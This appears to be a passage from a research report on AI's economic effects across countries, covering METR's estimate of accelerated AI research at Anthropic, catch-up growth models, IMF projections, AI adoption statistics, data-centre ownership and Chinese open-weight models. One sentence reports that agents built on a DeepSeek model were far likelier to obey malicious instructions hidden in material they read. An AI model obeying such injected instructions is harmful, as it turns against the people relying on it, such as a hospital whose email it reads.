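METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some of the best public evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as before, but that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers'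 models.

METR's rough guess is that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers speed up, so the redactions are also a small example of a leading developer trying to prevent copying.

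If AI has doubled the speed of AI research, this is evidence for part of the feedback that could make λx positive. But progress could double in speed once and then continue at the new rate. For the speedup to compound, each improvement in AI would have to accelerate research enough to bring the next one sooner. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this happens, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

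In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the evidence for each step of this loop. METR's findings suggest that better models add much more research labour than Davidson had expected. They are also evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. But a shortage of compute for experiments could still stop the acceleration later, perhaps once progress reaches several times today's pace. Davidson now considers compounding progress more likely than before, but thinks it "could still go either way".

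Compounding progress at Anthropic would not by itself show that λx is positive, because λx describes the gap between the leader and the follower, which need not grow if both speed up equally. OpenAI has sped up as well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed how well OpenAI's pretrained models, before any further training, predict unseen text from the company's own code. Since early 2026 the models' errors on this measure have fallen about seven times faster than they did from 2022 through 2025. This can't be compared directly with METR's doubling, which uses a different measure.

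Anthropic may even have been catching up. A late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous commentator's running page, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly about a year later. If the same training method caused both changes, Anthropic's doubling came partly from a technique spreading from one company to another, which would be evidence for a negative λx. This explanation conflicts with METR's guess that AI assistance caused most of the current acceleration, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge between them.

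Both companies are American, so neither comparison measures a gap between countries. A better test would be whether the best Chinese models and the best open-weight models are falling further behind the frontier. Even a growing gap would not prove that λx is positive, because the leader might just have more chips. Researchers would need evidence that the leader's better AI was widening the gap faster than copying could close it, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

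## Economic models of late adoption in developing countries

A developing country can fall further behind if it starts using AI later, while early users are growing fast, even if nobody withholds AI from it and the technological gap with the leader stops widening. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) estimates that, in its central case, such a delay would leave average income in developing countries after 25 years at about a fifth of what it would otherwise have been. Its author, Rafael Latham-Proença, makes grants for this philanthropic funder to help poorer countries grow. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), who assume much slower growth, expect AI to widen the gap between the United States and low-income countries by less than 3 percent in ten years.

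### The catch-up model

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, treats an economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck, welding a joint or filing taxes. Machines do a share f of the tasks and people do the rest. Total output is:

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. Each machine task gets an equal share of the machines, and each human task gets an equal share of the workers. All the tasks are necessary, so doing a lot of one can't make up for skipping another.

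If machines do 40 percent of tasks, doubling the number of machines raises output by about 32 percent (2^0.4), because people still have to do the other tasks. If machines do 90 percent, output rises by about 87 percent. If they do everything, output doubles, and the country can keep investing in more machines without running short of workers. Growth therefore speeds up as machines do a larger share of tasks.

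In the frontier economies, f rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain. Poorer countries follow the same curve D years later.

### Why automation would come later

Automation saves less money where wages are low. Latham-Proença imagines a robot that replaces one worker and costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, the employer would save $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, a worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000.

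If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would take about 14 years to fall to $2,000. That estimate probably overstates the delay, because wages differ between countries more than the cost of the same amount of work does. A Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of a Seattle accountant's pay but process fewer accounts. If the robot could do the work of three people in Lilongwe, it would be worth using there once it cost $6,000, after about nine years.

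Poorer countries also face higher interest rates, which make machines more expensive, and the rates may rise further if investors move their money to fast-growing rich countries. Machines are less useful where electricity is unreliable or skilled managers are scarce. A Chinese car factory that already has many robots can easily add another, but Zambia has no car factories. Finally, AI is much better at mental work than physical work, and banking, law and software make up much more of the US economy than of Mali's, which relies more on farming and mining.

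The model leaves out this difference in the type of work. It combines the other three reasons into one number, R, which is how much less favourable the cost of machines relative to labour is in the poorer country. The lag is the time that falling machine costs take to make up for this disadvantage:

D = h × log₂(R)

Here h is the number of years machine costs take to halve. If they halve every three years and the disadvantage is tenfold, the lag is 3 × 3.32, or about ten years. A twentyfold disadvantage requires one more halving, so the lag is 13 years.

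R has not been measured. Latham-Proença chose a ten-year lag mainly because, in Comin and Mestieri's historical estimates, slower countries adopted the internet, personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after faster ones. Latham-Proença added the other few years to allow for less intensive use. The tenfold disadvantage is roughly what a ten-year lag implies, so it adds little evidence that the lag would be that long.

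### What a ten-year lag would cost

In the central case, growth in the frontier economies rises from 2 percent a year to 18 percent over a 15-year take-off, by the end of which machines do everything. Poorer countries get the same 16-percentage-point boost from AI after a ten-year lag. The lag reduces their income by a growing percentage until year 25, when they too have the full boost. Without the lag, their income that year would have been e^(0.16 × 10), or 4.95, times as high.

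Poorer countries still get much richer in the model. Average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China starts at $4,200 and after 25 years reaches roughly $22,000 with the adoption lag, or $108,000 without it. Income in the frontier economies rises about 23-fold, so with the lag their lead over the poorer countries widens more than fourfold.

The income lost over the 25 years has a present value of about $1.2 quadrillion, or 11 years of current world output. Coefficient Giving values each year of faster adoption at about $42.6 trillion, which is what poorer countries would gain if the lag fell from ten years to nine. Removing the other nine years would be worth about three times as much per year on average, because the extra growth compounds.

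The result depends heavily on the settings:

| Setting | Lag | Final growth rate in frontier economies | Eventual income without the lag, as a multiple of income with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 10 years | 18% | 4.95 |
| Shorter lag | 5 years | 18% | 2.2 |
| Longer lag | 20 years | 18% | 24.5 |
| Machines take over three-quarters of remaining human tasks | 10 years | 12.1% | 2.7 |
| Machines take over half of remaining human tasks | 10 years | 7.7% | 1.8 |
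| Much slower growth | 10 years | 5% | 1.35 |

Faster progress in AI would reduce the eventual gap in this model, because the speed at which machine costs fall determines the length of both the take-off and the lag. If costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the take-off would last about 7.5 years and the lag about five, so the final multiple would be 2.2. A very fast take-off with a long lag would require something else to delay adoption, such as rich countries buying up a limited supply of robots.

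The model has no mechanism that closes the gap after year 25. Latham-Proença suggests that the gap could close if AI's boost to growth faded, because poorer countries would still be receiving the last of the boost after growth in the leading countries had slowed. Poorer countries might also catch up while growth stayed high, but only if it came mainly from ideas that anyone can copy rather than from machines, whose owners want to be paid.

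### How much AI will add to growth

Most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to annual growth. If it added 0.3 points, adopting it ten years late would cost a poorer country about 3 percent of its income.

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper, discuss two estimates of how much AI will raise productivity over ten years. One is by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. They use the same method but very different numbers:

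| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of that work where using AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The productivity gain is the product of the first three numbers in each column and labour's share of total costs (about 57 percent). Most of the tenfold difference comes from the share of work AI ends up doing, which is 4.6 percent for Acemoglu and 30 percent for Aghion and Bunel. Both estimates rely on studies of AI from 2024 or earlier. METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, so Acemoglu's 4.6 percent now looks too low, at least for office work. Firms may still take years to use what the models can do.

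The 18 percent figure comes from a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and it isn't based on measurements either. In the scenario, a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year and the economy invests 56 percent of its income. The United States now invests about 23 percent and China about 30 percent, in the data Cerutti and colleagues use. Latham-Proença describes 18 percent as a benchmark, not a precise forecast.

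Even AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected growth of only about 5 percent a year in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. Latham-Proença replies that the experts were not assuming full automation. Simulations in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* produce explosive growth around the point of full automation, even when investors are cautious and workers can't move to other tasks.

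Full automation also requires robots that can do nearly all physical work. If they can't, poorer countries could specialise in the remaining work and export the results. Latham-Proença concedes that the argument for a large income gap would then matter much less.

### The IMF's projections

Cerutti and colleagues assume that AI does much less. They begin with a productivity gain for the United States of 1.5 percent over ten years in a low case and 4.3 percent in a high case, then adjust it for each group of countries:

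productivity gain = US gain × relative exposure × relative preparedness × access

Exposure, the share of jobs that overlap heavily with what AI can do, is about 60 percent in advanced economies, 42 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries. On the IMF's preparedness index, which covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, the United States scores 0.77, Germany 0.75, South Korea 0.73, India 0.49 and Nigeria 0.34. A country with half the US exposure and half the US preparedness would get a quarter of the US productivity gain.

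A model of the world economy then adds the effects of investment and trade. It gives these increases in output after ten years, compared with a world without the AI gains:

| Countries | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies, including South Korea | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
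| Other emerging markets, mostly in Asia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The United States gains twice as much as low-income countries in percentage terms, but both gains are small. Even in the high case, the ratio of U.S. income to that of low-income countries grows by only about 2.6 percent. Germany and South Korea gain nearly as much as the United States because their workforces and infrastructure are similar to its own.

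In another scenario, developing countries other than China have limited access to AI chips, data and software, which halves their productivity gains. Their output then rises by about one percentage point less on average. Advanced economies keep full access in every scenario, so the paper doesn't estimate what Germany or South Korea would lose if the US government cut off their access.

The ranking of countries follows largely from the formula, which assumes, for example, that half the preparedness brings half the gain. Nobody has established this. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements working paper covering 56 economies, also predicts that advanced economies will gain more in the short run. But it measures preparedness with the same IMF index, so the two papers are not fully independent.

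### Whether late adopters would catch up

In the catch-up model, Mali eventually automates as much of its economy as the United States. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies such as electricity and computers, which are still far from fully used in much of the world. Latham-Proença agreed that this assumption is probably too optimistic. If machines took over all human tasks in the frontier economies but only three-quarters of them in poorer countries, annual growth would settle at about 18 percent in the frontier economies and 12 percent in the poorer ones. The ratio of their incomes would then double roughly every 12 years.

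Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, provide some evidence for Andersen's view. They estimate that leaving the group of countries with the lowest productivity takes about 65 years on average for countries below a certain level of human capital (workers' skills and education) and about 25 years for those above it. A country below that level could therefore remain in the group for the whole 25-year period that Latham-Proença models. These estimates reflect past technologies, though, and Imam and Temple think AI could help poorer countries catch up if it makes learning and adapting new methods cheaper.

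A Nigerian chemical plant that can't find enough engineers could get help from an AI model. The World Bank thinks AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if their governments act quickly. Cerutti and colleagues point to M-Pesa, the Kenyan service that let people send and save money by phone without a bank branch. Kenya adopted mobile payments faster than many rich countries because it had fewer banks.

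M-Pesa worked on phones that ordinary people could afford, but farms and building sites may need robots that cost much more. Cheap access to models is therefore most likely to shorten the adoption lag for work that mainly requires knowledge. Even there, access may not be enough. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, find that AI use in developing economies is mostly limited to a small group of professionals, and that language is one of the barriers.

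### The loss of low-wage exports

Much of East Asia grew by exporting manufactured goods that low-paid workers could make cheaply. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could prevent other countries from growing this way and even make some of them poorer than they are now.

They describe a developing country that has labour but no capital. It makes simple goods, such as textiles, and sells them to advanced economies, which combine them with their own capital. World output is:

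Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

In a model with only capital and labour, owners of capital receive a share of the world's output and workers receive the rest. A technology that lets machines do some of the workers' tasks makes the world richer but gives workers a smaller share of output.

For example, suppose there are two units of capital for each unit of labour and α rises from 0.3 to 0.4. World output rises by about 7 percent, but wages fall by about 8 percent, and so does the country's income, since it has only labour to sell. A government could tax the winners to compensate the losers if they lived in the same country, but no institution can do this on a large scale across borders.

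Wages can rise if capital is plentiful enough compared with labour (more than about 4.7 units to one in this example), because the increase in output then outweighs workers' smaller share. Higher profits may also lead people to invest in more capital, which raises the demand for labour. If nothing else is scarce, workers are better off in the long run. But if land or natural resources limit production, their owners may take the gains and leave workers permanently worse off.

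Trade changes the wage argument about automation. A robot that costs $50,000 a year can't compete with a worker in Lilongwe who earns $2,000, whether the robot is in Malawi or abroad. But as robots get cheaper, a foreign factory with cheap loans and reliable power could get that cost down to $2,000 years before a Malawian factory does. During those years, Malawi could lose its exports without gaining from automation.

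Estimates of how many jobs AI could automate within a country leave out jobs lost to automation abroad. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs at risk in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. An Ethiopian garment worker whose job is not counted as at risk could still lose it if customers switched to a Chinese factory run by robots.

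Selling natural resources may not make up for the loss. Latham-Proença expects demand to rise for the minerals and energy needed to build and run machines, but Korinek and Stiglitz warn that AI could help rich countries use fewer resources, which would hurt oil exporters in particular. They suggest that developing countries look for growth in agriculture and services, and encourage technologies that make workers more useful instead of replacing them.

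Poorer countries could also lose investment. In the model in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), rich countries use more robots because their wages are high, and investors move capital there from the poorer country. The poorer country's output falls for a time, or permanently if robots replace only unskilled workers. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) similarly find that developing economies grow more slowly at first because capital becomes more expensive. They expect the divergence to be temporary but possibly long, and find that better skills and higher productivity would lead to earlier adoption.

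### Which assumptions separate the results

The catch-up model and the IMF projections differ mainly in how much AI speeds up growth in the leading economies. In Cerutti and colleagues' high case, AI adds about half a percentage point a year to US growth. At that rate, a ten-year lag would cost a poorer country about 5 percent of its income, compared with 80 percent in Latham-Proença's central case, and a 20-year lag would cost it about 10 percent. Someone who expects a modest boost from AI can therefore accept Latham-Proença's view of why poorer countries adopt technology late and still expect the income gap to change little.

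Whether poorer countries could lose in absolute terms depends more on how a model treats trade and investment. Latham-Proença leaves out both, so in that model a poorer country can't lose customers or investors and always ends up richer. Cerutti and colleagues include trade, but they treat AI as a productivity gain and don't model machines replacing workers. In the models of Korinek and Stiglitz and of Alonso and colleagues, machines can lower the value of what a poorer country sells, so its income can fall while the world gets richer. The effect on a country such as Ethiopia would then depend largely on how soon robots can sew clothes more cheaply than its workers, which none of these models predicts.

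## Where AI is used, hosted and paid for today

People in many allied countries use AI more than Americans do. Developing countries use it less, and the poorest probably use it very little. Data centres and the companies that own them are much more geographically concentrated than users are. American firms receive most of what foreign customers pay for American models, although a few suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands earn large profits from the hardware. Users still keep much of the value of AI as long as competition, including from Chinese open-weight models, holds prices down.

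### How many people use AI

Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison of AI use across countries, estimating the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang et al., 2025) explains the method. Microsoft starts with the share of Windows users who use AI, then scales it up using estimates of how many people have computers and how much each country relies on phones instead.

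| | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| United Kingdom | 42.2% | 43.7% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Germany | 31.1% | – |
| South Africa | 23.1% | – |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
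| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |

Most of the first-quarter figures are from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The one for South Africa, the highest of any African country measured, is from Davison's *SA's AI future is leaving millions behind* (2026). The second-quarter figures are from press reports: Nam's *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (2026), the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) and, for the United States and Japan, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

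The United States ranks 21st in AI use, though its companies build most of the best models. South Korea's rate of use rose by 15 percentage points in a year. Microsoft attributes part of the growth in Asia to models that work better in local languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English on one knowledge test, while GPT-5's scores in the two languages were two points apart on a harder test.

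The gap in AI use between the Global North (roughly, the rich industrial countries) and the Global South grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026. The South isn't catching up, but in relative terms it has hardly fallen further behind. The Northern rate was 1.75 times the Southern rate at the start of that period and 1.78 times at the end, and in the latest quarter use grew slightly faster in the South in percentage terms.

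Internet access accounts for much of the difference in AI use between North and South. About 90 percent of people in the North have it, compared with 66 percent in the South. Dividing AI use by internet access gives roughly 31 percent for the North and 23 percent for the South, a ratio of 1.3. This probably exaggerates the role of the internet a little, because Microsoft uses internet access to produce its estimates of AI use.

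Microsoft's data on AI use are weakest for poor countries, where it matters most whether the benefits are spreading. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that countries with too little data are given their region's average, which is why several in sub-Saharan Africa have identical values. A regional average can't show whether Kenya, for example, is pulling ahead of its neighbours. Web-traffic data suggest that in mid-2025 about 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with about 5 percent in middle-income countries and 0.7 percent in low-income ones.

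Microsoft's estimate for China is the other large problem. *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (The Star, 2026) reports that Microsoft lacked consolidated data for China, Russia and Iran and only partly captured use on Apple devices. *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (Campus Technology, 2026) gives Microsoft's estimate of AI use in China, from an earlier edition, as 15.4 percent. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet users, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. The two sources define users differently, but a method that starts from Windows computers could easily miss people who use Chinese apps on their phones. China has more than a fifth of the developing world's working-age people, so using the Center's figure would raise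 the average for the Global South by four or five points and remove over a third of the gap, though it would not change the figure for Kenya.

Anthropic reports that the United States accounted for 21.6 percent of the use of its model Claude in 2025. India was second, with 5.8 percent in November 2025, according to the company's brief on India. Anthropic adjusts for population by dividing a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use. In September 2025 South Korea scored 3.7, the United States 3.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. eTrade for all reports that high-income countries average 2.02 and every other income group is below 1.

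Anthropic says income per person explains differences in Claude use between countries well. It estimated that 1 percent more income goes with about 0.7 percent more use per person, which would mean that people in a country ten times as rich use Claude about five times as much. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes how well income explains adoption, and argues that the research doesn't support a newspaper headline about AI deepening inequality. Programmers use Claude heavily, Anthropic doesn't offer it in China, and many people in poorer countries may prefer a free rival, so Anthropic's usage figures are better evidence about who uses an expensive frontier model for skilled work than about who uses AI in general.

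### How much work people do with it

Microsoft counts someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once in three months as a user, just as it counts an engineer who works with AI all day. Nam reports that users in the Global South focus more on learning and skills, while those in the North more often use AI for shopping, looking up information and getting feedback. If so, users in the South may get more out of each hour, but neither kind of use shows that companies have changed how they work.

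In August and September 2026, the Bank of Korea asked 16,342 employed people whether they used generative AI at work. Telecompaper's *AI adoption rises among South Korean workers but productivity gains are limited* (2026) reports that 66.5 percent said yes, up from 51.8 percent in 2025, but that productivity gains have been limited so far. The comparable American figure is 43 percent, according to 송 (2026), in *한국, AI 업무활용률 '최고'… 66.5%로 美 43% 등 앞서*.

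European firms use AI less intensively. In a late-2025 European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms, which CFR summarises, 27 percent did not use AI, 33 percent used it infrequently, 31 percent moderately and 7 percent significantly. Firms most often blamed a lack of AI skills, which fits Ding's argument about engineering knowledge.

The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, surveyed 1,666 firms in emerging markets, and 71 percent said they used AI. But most of those were only experimenting with it or using it in limited ways (Nordqvist, 2026, *Most emerging-market firms in an IFC survey use AI*). The survey focused on firms with venture-capital or private-equity backing, which are probably much keener on AI than a typical shop or farm.

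Fan and Nguyen valued the use of AI in each country and estimate that it saves working time worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of output. Their index of how concentrated this value is among a few professionals is close to 1 in developing economies and averages 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income ones, and it is falling in many countries. The dollar figure is the cost of the hours saved, so a firm gains that much only if its staff use the time well.

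The adoption figures and surveys closely resemble the historical pattern that Comin and Mestieri found. AI arrived almost everywhere within months, but countries differ widely in how intensively they use it. Germany and South Korea use it much more intensively than most African countries do.

### Hosting a data centre and owning one

The most widely quoted estimates put 75 percent of AI compute in the United States and 15 percent in China. They come from a database of about 500 AI computing clusters, built with the research group Epoch AI and described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025). These shares are rough because the database covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2025, and Chinese owners have become more secretive. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom have long had powerful scientific supercomputers, but their shares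 of AI compute were marginal. Companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in the database, up from 40 percent in 2019.

Researchers at Oxford University found that 32 countries, or about one in six, had large AI data centres in 2025. Africa and South America had almost none.

A country can host a data centre without controlling it. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes between where a data centre is, which country's company runs it, and which country's company supplied the chips. If Microsoft builds a data centre near Paris, France hosts it, but no French company runs it or supplied its chips. According to the Oxford data, American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations rent for AI work. Epoch AI estimated that a handful of American technology companies, led by Google, owned more than 60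 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

A country that hosts a foreign-owned data centre gets construction work, some permanent jobs, property taxes and electricity sales. Its laws apply on the site, and its government could in principle seize the building in an emergency. But the owner decides who may rent the chips, collects the profit and can stop maintaining the software. The owner is also subject to its home country's laws. In June 2025 a senior lawyer for Microsoft France told the French Senate that the company could not rule out handing French citizens' data to the US authorities without France's consent.

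Poorer countries may have to choose between a foreign-owned data centre and none. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion data centre in Kenya that would run on geothermal power. If such a project is built, Kenya's ministries could run AI in Kenya under Kenyan data-protection law, but two foreign companies would decide when to upgrade it and which customers to serve. It would still be worth having, though it would be a weaker fallback than a Kenyan-owned data centre.

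Where a model is hosted matters less for ordinary use than the political attention to it suggests. A Korean doctor waiting for a summary of a patient's notes won't notice whether the model runs in Seoul or Virginia. The location matters more if the hospital isn't allowed to send records abroad, if the network fails, or if the supplier's government ends access.

### What innovators usually keep

William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The rest went mainly to consumers through lower prices. Nordhaus counted only profit above a normal return on investment. He inferred that this profit was small because prices fell almost as fast as rising productivity reduced costs.

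The 2.2 percent is calculated from the share of the value innovators kept at first, about 7 percent, and the rate at which that share shrank as competitors copied them, about 20 percent a year. The share was about 3.6 percent after three years and less than 1 percent after ten.

Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only 2 percent of the value of their innovations. If AI developers did the same, it would hardly matter to a German firm that its model came from California. But the estimate doesn't show which countries received the other 98 percent. Most of the innovators' customers were American, so nearly all of the value can go to consumers while most of it stays in the innovators' country. The 2 percent is also an average across everything from better tyres to computers, and a few innovators kept far more.

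There are good reasons to expect AI developers to do better than average. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and customers who rent access can't take the product apart as easily as they could a spinning machine. But rivals have caught up quickly so far, and a business can often switch suppliers by editing a few lines of code.

One estimate for American consumers puts the developers' share of generative AI's value close to Nordhaus's starting figure. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, which comes to about $97 billion for 82 million users over 2024. The main developers' revenue from generative AI in the United States that year was about $7 billion, or about 7 percent of the combined $104 billion. Nordhaus counted profit rather than revenue, so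 his measure would give a smaller share. But people are bad at valuing things they get free, and the estimate leaves out businesses, which pay more.

### Foreign revenue and prices

Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude was outside the United States. The share of revenue from abroad is probably lower, because many foreign users pay less than Americans or nothing at all. OpenAI, for instance, began selling a subscription in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees a month, or less than $5, when its standard American plan cost $20.

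In the year to June 2025, Microsoft earned $137 billion, or 49 percent of its revenue, outside the United States. Most of this came from ordinary software and cloud services, but the company sells AI to the same customers. If AI developers come to earn a similar share abroad, foreign customers will be paying for about half of the industry.

The price of any given level of AI ability has fallen fast. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on various tests. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. A Kenyan ministry content with last year's quality can therefore get it for a small fraction of last year's price.

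Customers who always want the best model don't see prices fall anywhere near 50-fold. The newest models cost more per word and write more words, since they reason at length before they answer and can work for hours on one task. A firm's bill can therefore rise even as the price of what it used to buy collapses. The frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and the cheap ones, determines how much a developer can charge such firms.

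### Suppliers in allied countries

Some allies earn money whichever American developer wins. These are approximate results for 2025:

| Company | Country | What it supplies | Revenue | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography machines | $37 billion | $11 billion |
| TSMC | Taiwan | Manufacture of advanced chips | $122 billion | $55 billion |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | Memory chips | $68 billion | $30 billion |

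Not all of this comes from AI, since TSMC also makes phone chips and SK Hynix sells laptop memory, but AI was the main reason for the growth. SK Hynix and its Korean rival Samsung benefited in two ways, because AI chips need a special kind of fast memory and the rush to make it left ordinary memory scarce and expensive.

Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, made about $120 billion in profit in the year to January 2026, more than the three suppliers combined. Some of the suppliers' profits also go to foreign investors, who own more than 70 percent of TSMC, for example. Taiwan still keeps the wages, taxes and skills, and the bargaining power that comes with being hard to replace.

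Few countries have such companies. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said in October 2026 that AI was increasingly shaping nations' economic fortunes, while its benefits were concentrating in a small group of countries (Patel, 2026, *AI boom fuelling global growth but widening economic divide, IMF warns*). South Korea is in that group both as a heavy user of AI and as a seller of parts. Germany has a few specialised suppliers, such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors and lenses for ASML's machines.

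### Following 100 dollars

Suppose a German machine-tool maker spends $100 on an American model. The split below is invented, but it reflects the fact that compute is the developers' largest cost and that chip designers have very high margins. The developer keeps $30 for staff, sales and any profit, and spends $70 on compute to answer the firm's requests and to train the next model.

| Who receives it | Data centre in Virginia | Data centre in Frankfurt |
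|---|---|---|
| American developer | $30 | $30 |
| American cloud company | $12 | $12 |
| American chip designers and other US hardware firms | $29 | $29 |
| Local builders, power companies and site staff | $16 (US) | $16 (Germany) |
| Taiwanese manufacturers | $8 | $8 |
| Korean memory makers | $4 | $4 |
| ASML and its European suppliers | $1 | $1 |
| **Total to the United States** | **$87** | **$71** |

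Moving the data centre to Frankfurt brings Germany at most $16. The other $71 still goes to American companies because they own the model, the cloud service and the chip designs. A German-owned cloud company could capture another $12 and a German developer as good as the American one another $30, but the chips would remain mostly American.

The payments leave out what the firm gains from using the service. If the software it writes with the model is worth $300, the firm gains $200 after paying for the service. Suppose $25 of the American receipts is profit above a normal return, most of it going to the chip designer. American innovators then keep $25 of a combined gain of $225, or 11 percent. That is more than Nordhaus's starting figure of 7 percent, but Germany gets most of the value. If the developer had no close rival and raised its price to $280, the firm would still buy, but its gain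 would shrink to $20 and the American share would rise to more than 90 percent.

### Chinese open-weight models

The German firm's best protection against a price of $280 is having another model available that does nearly the same job, even if the firm never uses it. Suppose it could run a Chinese open-weight model on a rented German server for $20 and the resulting software would be worth $250, a gain of $230. The American developer has to leave the firm at least as well off, so it can't charge more than $70. If the Chinese model were much worse, so that the software was worth only $100, the American developer could charge up to $220.

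The strength of this protection depends on how far behind the open models are. Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average. Nearly all the leading Chinese models in that comparison were open-weight. The calculation covers only released models, so it understates the gap with the models American companies use internally. If AI progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a seven-month lag now means twice the difference in ability it did before. US export controls on chips could also lengthen the lag.

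Benchmarks can also miss weaknesses. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models and found them behind the best American models, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity. Agents built on one of the DeepSeek models were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. That is a risk for, say, a hospital that lets an AI agent read incoming email. However, the center has a mission to promote American AI, and newer Chinese models may do better.

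Many developers have decided that Chinese open models are good enough. In the year to August 2025, Chinese models accounted for 17 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, slightly more than American models. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since a company may download a model a thousand times for automated tests, or download it once and serve a million customers. No one can count the users of a model that runs on private servers, so most statistics on AI use probably miss a large part of this use.

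Chinese models seem to do particularly well where American products are expensive or unavailable. In its report on the second half of 2025, Microsoft (2026) estimated that Africans used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, which matters where $20 a month is a large part of a salary. Developers can also use open models to build what the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* calls "small AI", cheap tools for specific tasks that work in local languages. A Kenyan company could adapt an open model to Swahili court records and run it without asking anyone's permission.

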